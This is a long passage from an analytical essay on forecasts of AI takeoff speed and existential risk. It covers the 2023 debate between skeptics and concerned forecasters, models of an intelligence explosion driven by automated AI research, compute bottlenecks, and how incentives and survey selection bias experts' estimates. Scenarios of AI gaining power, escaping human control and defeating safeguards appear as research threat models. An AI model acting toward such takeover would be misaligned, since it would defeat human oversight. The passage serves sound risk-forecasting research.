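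The difference in timing fits the skeptics' belief that large changes are slow. The skeptics spread the risk more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned did, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, but they too expected it to be concentrated in the first two centuries. Their medians work out at roughly 10% per century until 2100, 12% in the next century and between 2% and 3% per century after that. A policymaker who accepted the skeptics' figures would still have longer to prepare than one who accepted the concerned group's.

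### Weaknesses of the study

The institute chose the 22 participants to form two groups whose opinions were far apart, so the gap between them at the start doesn't show how much superforecasters and safety specialists disagree in general. The study is better evidence about whether discussion narrows such a gap, but with 11 people on each side, one person's change of mind can move a group's median.

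Open Philanthropy paid for the work, recommended or approved specialists, suggested reading for the skeptics and supplied a speaker. Its researchers were also to judge whether AI had caused any catastrophe. The concerned camp may therefore represent one network's view of AI risk. That influence doesn't easily explain why the skeptics held firm, though, since most of it should have pushed them toward concern.

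The unequal effort has a similar effect. The skeptics spent eighty hours on the project, enough to fairly test whether studying the case for danger persuades them. The project was a weaker test of whether specialists change their minds when they meet good objections, because the concerned group spent thirty-one hours and had no skeptical reading list. That group might have lowered its estimates further with as much preparation, or it might already have heard every objection.

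The superforecasters' record is a poor guide to how well they can forecast 2100, because questions in one large project that established it stayed open for an average of only 214 days. The evidence on conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?") is also thin. On a question about AI causing two escalating disasters by 2030, the concerned group's median answer changed from much more worried to less worried when participants spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes. Participants were also unreliable judges of their own reactions. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but within weeks several had lowered them because policymakers were paying attention to the risk.

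The results are from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymized data and code, so other researchers could ask similar people the same questions today and compare the answers.

### How to run it better

The simplest way to improve the study would be to add a comparison group. Researchers could recruit twice as many people, have half of them debate, and ask the other half only to update their forecasts on the same dates. If concerned participants who didn't debate also lowered their forecasts from 25% to 20%, the news would be the likely cause, but if only the debaters changed theirs, it would probably be the debate.

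An organization with no stake in the outcome should choose the participants and include some with intermediate views. Each camp should write a reading list for the other and spend about the same time on it. Judges could then read short statements of the skeptical case, some by skeptics and some by concerned participants imitating them, and try to tell which were which. If the judges did no better than chance, that would be stronger evidence that the concerned participants understood the skeptical case than the researchers' own impression.

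The questions should also separate takeoff from control. Asking for three dates would largely achieve this: when AI will match people at nearly all cognitive work, when it will far surpass them, and when it will have more influence than they do over what happens. The time between the first two dates would measure takeoff, and the time between the last two would measure how long people can stay in charge of AI much more capable than themselves. In the 2023 study, the gap between 2045 and 2450 combined these two intervals.

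Rosenberg and colleagues suggest working with fewer people who get on especially well, giving them research assistants, and having them meet in person over a longer period. They would also like to try the method on another bitterly disputed subject, to find out whether AI risk is unusual. Simply adding hours may not help much, because participants in 2023 mostly exchanged existing arguments. The answer to the study's best single question was likely to close only about 5% of the gap, and might not come until the end of 2030.

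Scientists who use this method can often test their disagreements. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as opponents jointly designing decisive tests. Nobody can yet run a decisive test of predictions about 2100, but Kim, Xander and Dean could have tested part of their dispute. They might have chosen a small AI research project, predicted how much the latest models would speed it up and how much ten times the computing power would, and then paid two teams to find out.

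## Arguing from precedent and arguing from a feedback model

After eight weeks of shared reading and debate, the two camps in the 2023 study still disagreed almost as much as before, so Rosenberg and colleagues looked for disagreements more basic than those about AI. One was the reference class each camp started from. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants tended to start from what has happened to other animals. Less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

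If people disagree about takeoff speed because they choose different precedents, those precedents should imply very different speeds, and people who choose the same one should roughly agree.

### What each precedent suggests

| Precedent | What happened | Takeoff it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, cars, personal computers | Each took decades to raise productivity measurably | Decades, for AI's effect on the world |
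| Failed alarms such as Y2K | The predicted disaster didn't happen | No particular speed, but doubt about any dramatic forecast |
| Industrial Revolution | World economic growth rose over about two centuries | Generations |
| Hanson's growth eras | Growth became at least 60 times as fast, twice | A few years |
| Arrival of *Homo sapiens* | One species came to dominate the others | Abrupt, but with no obvious figure in years |

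Two of the skeptics argued from the first two precedents. "Ash" used the rule of thumb that consumers should already be buying any new technology that will be widespread in 2030. By that rule, in 2023, virtual reality had a chance and robots with human-level skills had none. "Blake" compared the other camp's scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because many stored the year as two digits. Y2K is an ambiguous example because companies and governments spent heavily on repairs beforehand, which may have prevented the failures.

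Robin Hanson argues from precedent by dividing human history into three eras of roughly steady growth. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. Farming made growth nearly 280 times as fast, and industry made it 60 times as fast again. If AI brought another speedup in that range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

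The same history can be used to estimate how long the change might take. Growth rose from its farming-era rate to its industrial rate over about 200 years, from the mid-1700s to the mid-1900s. That is 22% of a farming-era doubling time, and 22% of today's 15-year doubling time is a little over three years. A forecaster can therefore use the Industrial Revolution to predict a change lasting two centuries or about three years, depending on whether they count in calendar years or in doublings of the old economy. History gives little basis for choosing between the two, because Hanson's sequence contains only two transitions and estimates of prehistoric output are largely guesswork.

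The arrival of *Homo sapiens* is harder to use as a precedent for takeoff speed. Humans rose almost instantly by the standards of evolution, but took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world. The precedent is more useful for thinking about who ends up in control. "Teshi", a concerned participant, expected AI's aims to determine the planet's future much as human aims now outweigh those of other mammals.

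Some concerned participants thought all such comparisons were of little use, because AI would change the world too much. For example, according to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. If AI did all the research, a company could expand its workforce by making AI cheaper to run. The price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a 100-fold expansion would take between eight months and two years, although some of the fall in price came from better chips.

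### How the feedback model works

The alternative to arguing from precedent is to model how AI would speed up AI research. The usual model depends mostly on one number, r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative research effort on AI software doubles the software's quality twice.

Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, data and code. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) count software as having doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI has improved in some other equally useful way.

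If AI does all the research and r is 1, cumulative effort has to double for each doubling of software, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling also provided twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. For other values of r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

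The table starts with a doubling that takes three months, which Davidson and Houlden assume is the recent pace.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 4 days | 10 months |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eleven months. Real software can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to do all AI research would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude short of the limit, and they call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

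The formula also assumes that a thousand researchers progress a thousand times as fast as one, but in practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent by 0.3 in their middle case. With r at 2, each doubling then takes 90% as long as the last, compared with 71% without the adjustment.

Their middle estimate of r is only 1.2, so each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. Most of the speed in that case comes from an initial jump. They assume the same 900-fold increase in research labor that interviewers asked current and former AI company staff to consider in 2024, and guess that it would make software progress about eight times as fast. Across all their simulations, they find a roughly 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.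 Someone can therefore accept the feedback model without expecting a takeoff of days or weeks, and if r is low enough, the model predicts that progress will slow down.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in research effort with the software improvement that followed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Its central estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the estimate for language models had a 90% range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

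Chan and colleagues calculated from the averages of these results that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But the averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in each other's way. If doubling them made progress only 1.5 times as fast, Davidson and Houlden's middle assumption, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up in about three years.

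Davidson and Houlden reached their own figure for r by starting from one estimate and adjusting it five times.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add: efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Add: improvements made after the initial training | 4 |
| Subtract: computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Subtract: no larger generation of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
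| Subtract: returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Every adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so modestly revising any of them could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and write that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to using a single r. Doing so treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one, which implies that enough first-year students could outdo the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli instead measures returns on efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and returns on capability, meaning what share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people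 delay the rest, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency, but the ranges for both estimates extend well below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

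These models also depend partly on precedent. Their data come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew quickly, so estimates of r may attribute to software some gains that depended on more chips. Ho and Whitfill add that economists developed the underlying equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, that number would grow by factors of ten. Someone who extrapolates r that far is also relying on a reference class, the recent history of AI research.

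### The dispute about computing power

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and others who have worked at the research group Epoch AI object that research needs computing power as well as insight. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch's version of the argument. If insight and computing power are complements, like bakers and ovens, the acceleration lasts only until computing power runs short. Epoch conceded that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly the two depend on each other in AI research, but noted that such dependence is common elsewhere in the economy. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett later doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms much more than tenfold.

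Suppose a company gains a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, progress doesn't speed up at all. A standard intermediate model gives researchers and computing power fixed weights. Ho and Whitfill put the weight on computing power at about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. The extra researchers then make progress ten times as fast (the cube root of 1,000), and the effective r falls to a third of the original estimate, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is well below the threshold for an explosion.

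Davidson and Houlden adjusted for the same problem but reduced r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If they had divided it by three, their final estimate would have been about 0.5. They chose a smaller reduction partly because the most informative experiments are about as large as the leading models. Those models have grown along with companies' computing power, so companies haven't been able to run more such experiments each year. Growth in computing power may therefore have contributed less to software progress than it appears to have.

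They also cite a survey in which the *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of the computing power. The researchers said about 40%, which implies a weight of roughly one-fifth on computing power. A weight of two-thirds would make progress nearly 80% slower. The researchers were guessing, but if they were right, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r would fall by about a fifth and mostly stay above 1.

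Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for the answer in how companies spend money. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have bought far more computing power per employee. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the two inputs can readily replace each other and below 1 if each depends on the other.

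Whitfill and Wu's first model used raw computing power and gave 2.58, which would allow an explosion. Their second used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, and gave a figure indistinguishable from zero, which would almost certainly rule out an explosion. The 27 data points are too few and too rough to show which model is right. For example, they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024.

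Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson replied to the objection in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They agree that limited computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but point out that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power an experiment needs. A company with fixed hardware could therefore run more experiments over time. But better algorithms also make it possible to train larger models, and if useful experiments have to grow with those models, each one would still need as much computing power as before.

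Another reply is to imagine an AI company with one-thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. If its progress would be far slower, labor must matter a great deal, and a large increase in labor might speed progress up. But cutting labor can slow progress more than adding labor speeds it up. A bakery that already has enough bakers for its ovens gains little by hiring more, even though it would make much less bread if it lost most of them.

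Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. For now, the evidence is compatible with both views. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier work by Erdil and colleagues and concluded that returns high enough for runaway growth in software were plausible but not established. Toner and colleagues describe the more general difficulty of telling whether a bottleneck nobody has seen does not exist or has not started to matter yet.

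### Five steps or five safeguards

The two camps also calculated risk differently. Someone who sees disaster as the end of a long chain might list five steps: people build AI far more capable than themselves, it develops goals that conflict with human survival, it gains enough power to act on them, people fail to stop it, and it kills everyone, including those in remote places. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

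Someone who thinks of survival as the end of a long chain might instead list five safeguards: researchers learn how to give AI safe goals, every developer uses the method, monitoring catches the mistakes, governments restrain reckless companies, and nobody steals an unsafe system. If all five are necessary and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.9^5, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of failure, even though this person seems more optimistic at every stage.

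Both calculations are easy to get wrong. A forecaster who splits one 50% step into two should give each part about 71%, because giving each part 50% would halve the estimated risk without any new evidence. Splitting a safeguard without adjusting the probabilities raises the estimated risk.

People also tend to forget that the stages affect each other. An AI that has gained great power is harder to stop, so the later steps may be more likely than the first. If the first step has a 50% chance of happening and the other four have 80% each, the chance of disaster is 20%. Similarly, a society competent enough to solve the first safety problem will probably handle the next. If the first safeguard has a 90% chance of working and the other four have 98% each, the chance of failure is 17%. These corrections bring the two lists close to agreement, where before they gave 3% and 41%.

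The 2023 participants noticed this difference. Teshi called the skeptics' approach "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was about the long chain of steps. One of them, "Gus", put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some fellow skeptics would consider that high.

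Takeoff speed affects both calculations. Someone who expects takeoff to last a month, leaving little time to respond, has reason to rate each step as more likely and each safeguard as less reliable. A disagreement about speed can therefore lead to a much larger one about risk.

### The evidence each side trusts

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent.

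One forecasting question shows the difference. It asked whether, by 2030, somebody would find a theoretical solution to giving AI safe goals that most people who had studied it carefully agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would cut their estimated risk of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. Experts chosen by the concerned side would judge whether the solution counted, so the answers may partly reflect trust in those experts.

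Participants also differed over whose change of mind would be informative. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics would learn more from superforecasters becoming worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably expected people whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, rather than planning to copy their peers.

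This difference in method describes the camps' disagreement better than any gap in their knowledge of AI, but it doesn't explain why a person prefers one method. Rosenberg and colleagues write that they don't know why, and suggest some mixture of knowledge, training, personality and social incentives. Each side knew its own method could fail. Concerned participants knew that people have often predicted upheavals that never came, and skeptics knew that no past case closely matches AI and that large changes sometimes happen quickly.

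The choice of method doesn't determine the answer. Hanson argues from precedent but can imagine an economy that doubles every few weeks. Ho and Whitfill use a feedback model, and one reasonable adjustment changes their estimates from an explosion to a slowdown. Some people may also choose a method because they like its conclusion.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested that the concerned camp makes long arguments because its position requires them, not because it prefers them. A skeptic can simply point out that nobody has ever built superhuman AI and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain what will be different and why, which always takes more steps. On this view, a skeptic who came to expect a fast takeoff would start making long arguments too.

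Another reader thought this was probably right but didn't help the concerned camp, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of why people have to make them, and this one had failed to persuade a group with good forecasting records. That is a fair reason to discount the argument, though someone who always favored precedent would also have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

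A third reader proposed a way to test whether the camps differ in how they think. If concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments about subjects unrelated to AI, they have a general method, which may be good or bad. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be defending a belief they already hold. The same test would work for skeptics' trust in precedent. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to see this studied, along with whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than those who don't.

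## Whether incentives and selection explain the gap

Some beliefs about takeoff pay better than others. Suppose a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 60%, and a critic attributes the estimate to the company's interests. The critic could mean that the researcher sincerely believes the figure but would have found the arguments weaker without owning shares in the company, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The critic could also mean that the researcher privately thinks 10% but says 60% because investors like to hear it. Or the researcher may have believed 60% since university and joined the company for that reason, which is selection.

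People who misstate their views in public might answer differently if they were anonymous, but people who have fooled themselves would give the same answer. Selection also makes agreement within a group weaker evidence, even when everyone is honest. If a thousand employees already expected a fast takeoff when they joined a company, their agreement doesn't independently confirm that one is coming.

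### Motives in both directions

| Group | Motives to predict speed or danger | Motives to predict slowness or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Investors pay for the prospect of rapid progress | Talk of danger invites regulation and lawsuits |
| Academics | An urgent topic attracts grants and attention | Colleagues respect sobriety and may ridicule talk of an explosion |
| Safety specialists | Their funding and importance depend on the danger | Officials and companies may prefer moderate advisers |
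| Superforecasters | A bold forecast that came true would make them famous | They built their reputations by betting against drama |

Companies have the most money at stake. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 said that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to manage investors' expectations. By contrast, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) accuses researchers and executives of playing down the danger to protect their livelihoods, and compares them to oil companies that dismissed worries about climate change despite knowing better.

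Self-respect can be as strong an incentive as money. The clearest first-hand account is Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he kept feeling good about his own research, "somehow looking the other way". He writes that it is painful to suspect that your life's work could be greatly destructive, and that people reach for reassuring arguments instead. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, he shortened his forecast for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

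This is good evidence that motivated reasoning can lower a leading academic's estimate of danger. It can't show how large the effect was, because the new models also gave him a reason to change his mind. People who have changed their minds may also be too quick to blame bias for their old opinions. Bengio warns that people on both sides, himself included, may still be fooling themselves.

In online discussions of the 2022 tournament, some people argued that safety specialists' jobs and status depend on the danger being high. Others replied that nobody who wanted wealth or fame would choose AI safety. Both can be right, since a person can take a badly paid job because they believe the danger is high, and then find it hard to change their mind once they work in the field.

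Superforecasters can have an incentive to slightly underrate rare events, because doing so can improve their records on ordinary questions. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that the disaster won't happen within ten years, and if it doesn't, the forecaster who said 0% will have the better score. But superforecasters don't always expect slower change than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median date for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work was three years earlier than the experts'.

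### What AI researchers say about each other

The 2025 interviews contain most of the direct testimony about careers. A professor told Field and colleagues that skepticism is part of academic culture, and that someone who doesn't criticize appears not to know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a leading AI company said that academics might lose funding for discussing it, but this is weaker evidence about universities than the other two remarks because it comes from outside academia.

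Company researchers described the reverse, saying that their colleagues regularly discuss AI improving itself and that their leaders encourage it. They added that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. Skeptical participants said that companies exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than academic reviewers. The most credible of these remarks are the ones people made about their own side, such as the professor's about academia and the company researchers' about who joins them.

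Fear of ridicule explains why an academic might keep quiet, but not why they would be skeptical in private. Field and colleagues promised anonymity, and the academics were still more skeptical than the company researchers. If ridicule shapes what academics believe, their skepticism should fade as the subject becomes respectable. It may be starting to become respectable, since Field reports that a leading AI conference hosted a workshop on self-improving AI in 2026.

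Participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". If a commercial motive were enough to make people believe in a fast takeoff, that belief should be common at those companies. However, this is the impression of very few people, and it does not fit easily with a larger survey in which Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest did.

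### Why the accusation is hard to test

Attributing an estimate to a motive chosen afterward gives no reason to distrust the estimate, because a critic can explain any number equally well this way. If a company researcher says 60%, the critic could call it hype, but the critic could also attribute an answer of 5% from the same researcher to fear of regulation.

By the simplest account of its interests, a company should want people to believe that progress will be fast and the results safe. But the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which company employees signed in July 2026, warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". According to Field, Anthropic and OpenAI both formally endorsed it. The employees were describing something fast and dangerous, which counts against the simple account. A critic can still say that warnings advertise how powerful a product is, or that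 large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Views on takeoff speed don't divide neatly by employer. Chan and colleagues come from both companies and universities, and one of them, the economist Anton Korinek, lists affiliations with both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Co-authors choose each other partly because they agree, so this shows only that people with different employers can share a view.

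Even a proven motive wouldn't make a forecast wrong. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says company leaders have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress. It suggests discounting their dates by perhaps a few years instead of ignoring them.

### Tests that could fail

| Test | Motivated reasoning | Insincerity | Selection |
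|---|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves a company and sells their shares | Their estimate drifts toward outsiders' | Their public estimate changes quickly | No change |
| Someone answers publicly, then anonymously | No change | The answers differ | No change |
| Someone starts to earn money for accuracy | Their estimate moves somewhat | Their stated estimate moves to what they believe | No change |
| Students give estimates before choosing a career | Future company staff agree with their classmates | Future company staff agree with their classmates | Future company staff already differ |

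Joining a company changes both what a person knows and what they stand to gain, so if a recruit starts to expect a faster takeoff, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Leaving is more informative because, for some months, a former employee still knows what the company has built but may no longer profit from its success. The four former employees in the 2025 interviews had mixed views on whether there is a clear path to automating AI research. That fits several explanations, since doubters may have been more likely to leave. No study appears to have followed the same AI researchers through a change of job, or to have questioned students and then tracked where they went to work.

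Evidence on private opinion is slightly better. Company researchers who spoke anonymously to Field and colleagues mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research, which is close to what their employers say in public. Field came to think that leading researchers often sincerely believe such automation is a few years off. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for which Grace and colleagues also promised anonymity, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. If employers' interests strongly distorted private estimates, those medians should differ, unless opposing biases cancelled out. However, "industry" in the survey includes many companies that have nothing to do with the most advanced AI.

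None of this evidence compares what the same person says in public and in private. Researchers could easily test for a difference by telling a random half of their respondents that their names will appear beside their answers. Field proposes that the US government hold regular, anonymous interviews with company researchers to learn what they themselves expect, as distinct from what their companies announce.

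Paying for accuracy is the hardest test to arrange, because nobody can settle a bet about 2100 soon enough. In the 2022 tournament, participants could earn bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts, and the gap remained. But there was no unpaid group for comparison, so this doesn't show whether money changed anyone's estimate.

Karger and colleagues did find two suggestive patterns in the tournament. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Karger and colleagues think people may search more freely for evidence on their own side when no result will soon embarrass them.

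A worried participant could answer that an intelligence explosion would produce the same pattern, because little unusual would happen until AI could do AI research, and enormous changes would follow soon after. The overestimates are also hard to explain if the worried participants were insincere. People who exaggerate on purpose know that their real estimate is lower, and they have little reason to exaggerate again when they are paid for correctly guessing other people's forecasts. The worried participants probably meant what they said, whether or not they had reasoned well.

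### Who joins a field

The best numbers on selection into a field concern timelines. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, analyzed public predictions made since 2000. About 85% of those working on AGI expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did, and the two groups' medians were 18 years apart. If people chose the specialty regardless of their expectations, and working in it didn't change those expectations, the 85% figure should have been about 50%.

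Selection is one explanation for the gap, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. But AGI researchers might also know more, or be too optimistic about their own projects. Grace found that all three explanations would produce similar graphs. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap, about two decades, as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. The data included only 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers, and they don't measure selection by views on takeoff speed.

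### Who answers a survey

A second round of selection happens when researchers decide whether to answer a survey. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect a fast takeoff. If 30% of them reply but only 10% of the others do, the survey gets 60 replies from researchers who expect a fast takeoff and 80 from the rest. About 43% of respondents would then expect a fast takeoff, compared with 20% of all the researchers. The overall response rate would be 14%, about the same as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

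Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65% of the people at their AGI conferences, 49% of those at the philosophy conference, 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association's members. Familiarity with the two researchers probably explains much of the difference. They had organized or hosted the conferences and announced the poll at the AGI meeting, but could reach the Greek researchers only through a mailing list.

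At the AGI conferences, 72 people replied and 39 didn't, and the median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 90%. If all 39 had answered zero, the median would have fallen to roughly the lower quartile of the replies received. In the Greek association, 26 people replied and about 224 didn't, so the missing answers could have moved that group's median of 55% to any figure. The higher response rate doesn't make the AGI participants typical of AI researchers, though.

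The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer the questionnaire, telling the organizers that it was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't replied, and three answered. They found no sign in those answers that non-respondents expected HLMI later. The other 25 ignored repeated requests, so their views are unknown.

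Later surveys compared respondents with non-respondents using public information.

| Survey | Response rate | How respondents differed |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 21% | Small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country |
| AI researchers, 2019 | About 20% | Less cited, and more often in universities |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 15% | Less often in industry, and less often highly cited |
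| Experts on AI's risks, 2024 | 25% | Slightly more from nonprofits and AI safety |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the second from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and the last from *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). In the 2024 survey, about 27% of the AI safety experts replied, compared with 24% of the others, a difference too small to distort the results much.

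For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50, sent at least four reminders and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. They then looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Neither shortfall should matter much, because respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, and highly cited authors were about as likely as everyone else to give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

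A greater worry is that the survey attracted people who were already preoccupied with AI's future. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, but that figure leaves out those who answered "a lot". One table in the paper suggests that about 40% of respondents chose one of those two answers, although other figures in that table conflict with the survey's overall results. The extinction estimates are a better check. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. The median for all respondents was also 5%, so an excess of preoccupied respondents can't have raised it.

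### Dietterich's objection

Checks on jobs and citations can't detect people who refuse because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Some asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

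His objection applies especially to takeoff, because a question about what happens within two years of HLMI has to assume HLMI. A researcher who considers the whole idea confused can either invent a number or decline to answer, and only those who invent a number affect the median. Dreyfus and Dietterich both declined, eleven years apart, for similar reasons.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers emails from strangers, and she suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Critics also pointed out that funders connected with effective altruism had supported AI Impacts. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, answered that she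 had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

The number of people who opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything gives some idea of how much refusals like Dietterich's could matter. Grace and colleagues report 492 such people and 2,778 respondents. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If all 492 had stayed and given less than 5%, that share would have dropped to 49%, and the median estimate to just under 5%. The true effect must be smaller, since many of them probably ran out of time.

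The remaining 15,000 or so people never opened the survey. Most of them can't have objected to its questions, though some may have seen earlier rounds through a link in the invitation. Researchers could learn more about this group by choosing a few hundred at random and offering each a much larger payment to answer two or three questions. A small trial before the main survey showed that payment gets replies from people who wouldn't otherwise respond.

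## Finding questions whose answers would change minds

People who disagree about AI often ask each other what would change their minds. A common answer is some dramatic event, such as an AI killing thousands of people. But if both sides think the event very unlikely, they will probably learn little by waiting for it. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute, and a good one needs a real chance of being answered either way.

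In the 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure how good each crux was. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would resolve by the end of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was.

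### How much one person would learn

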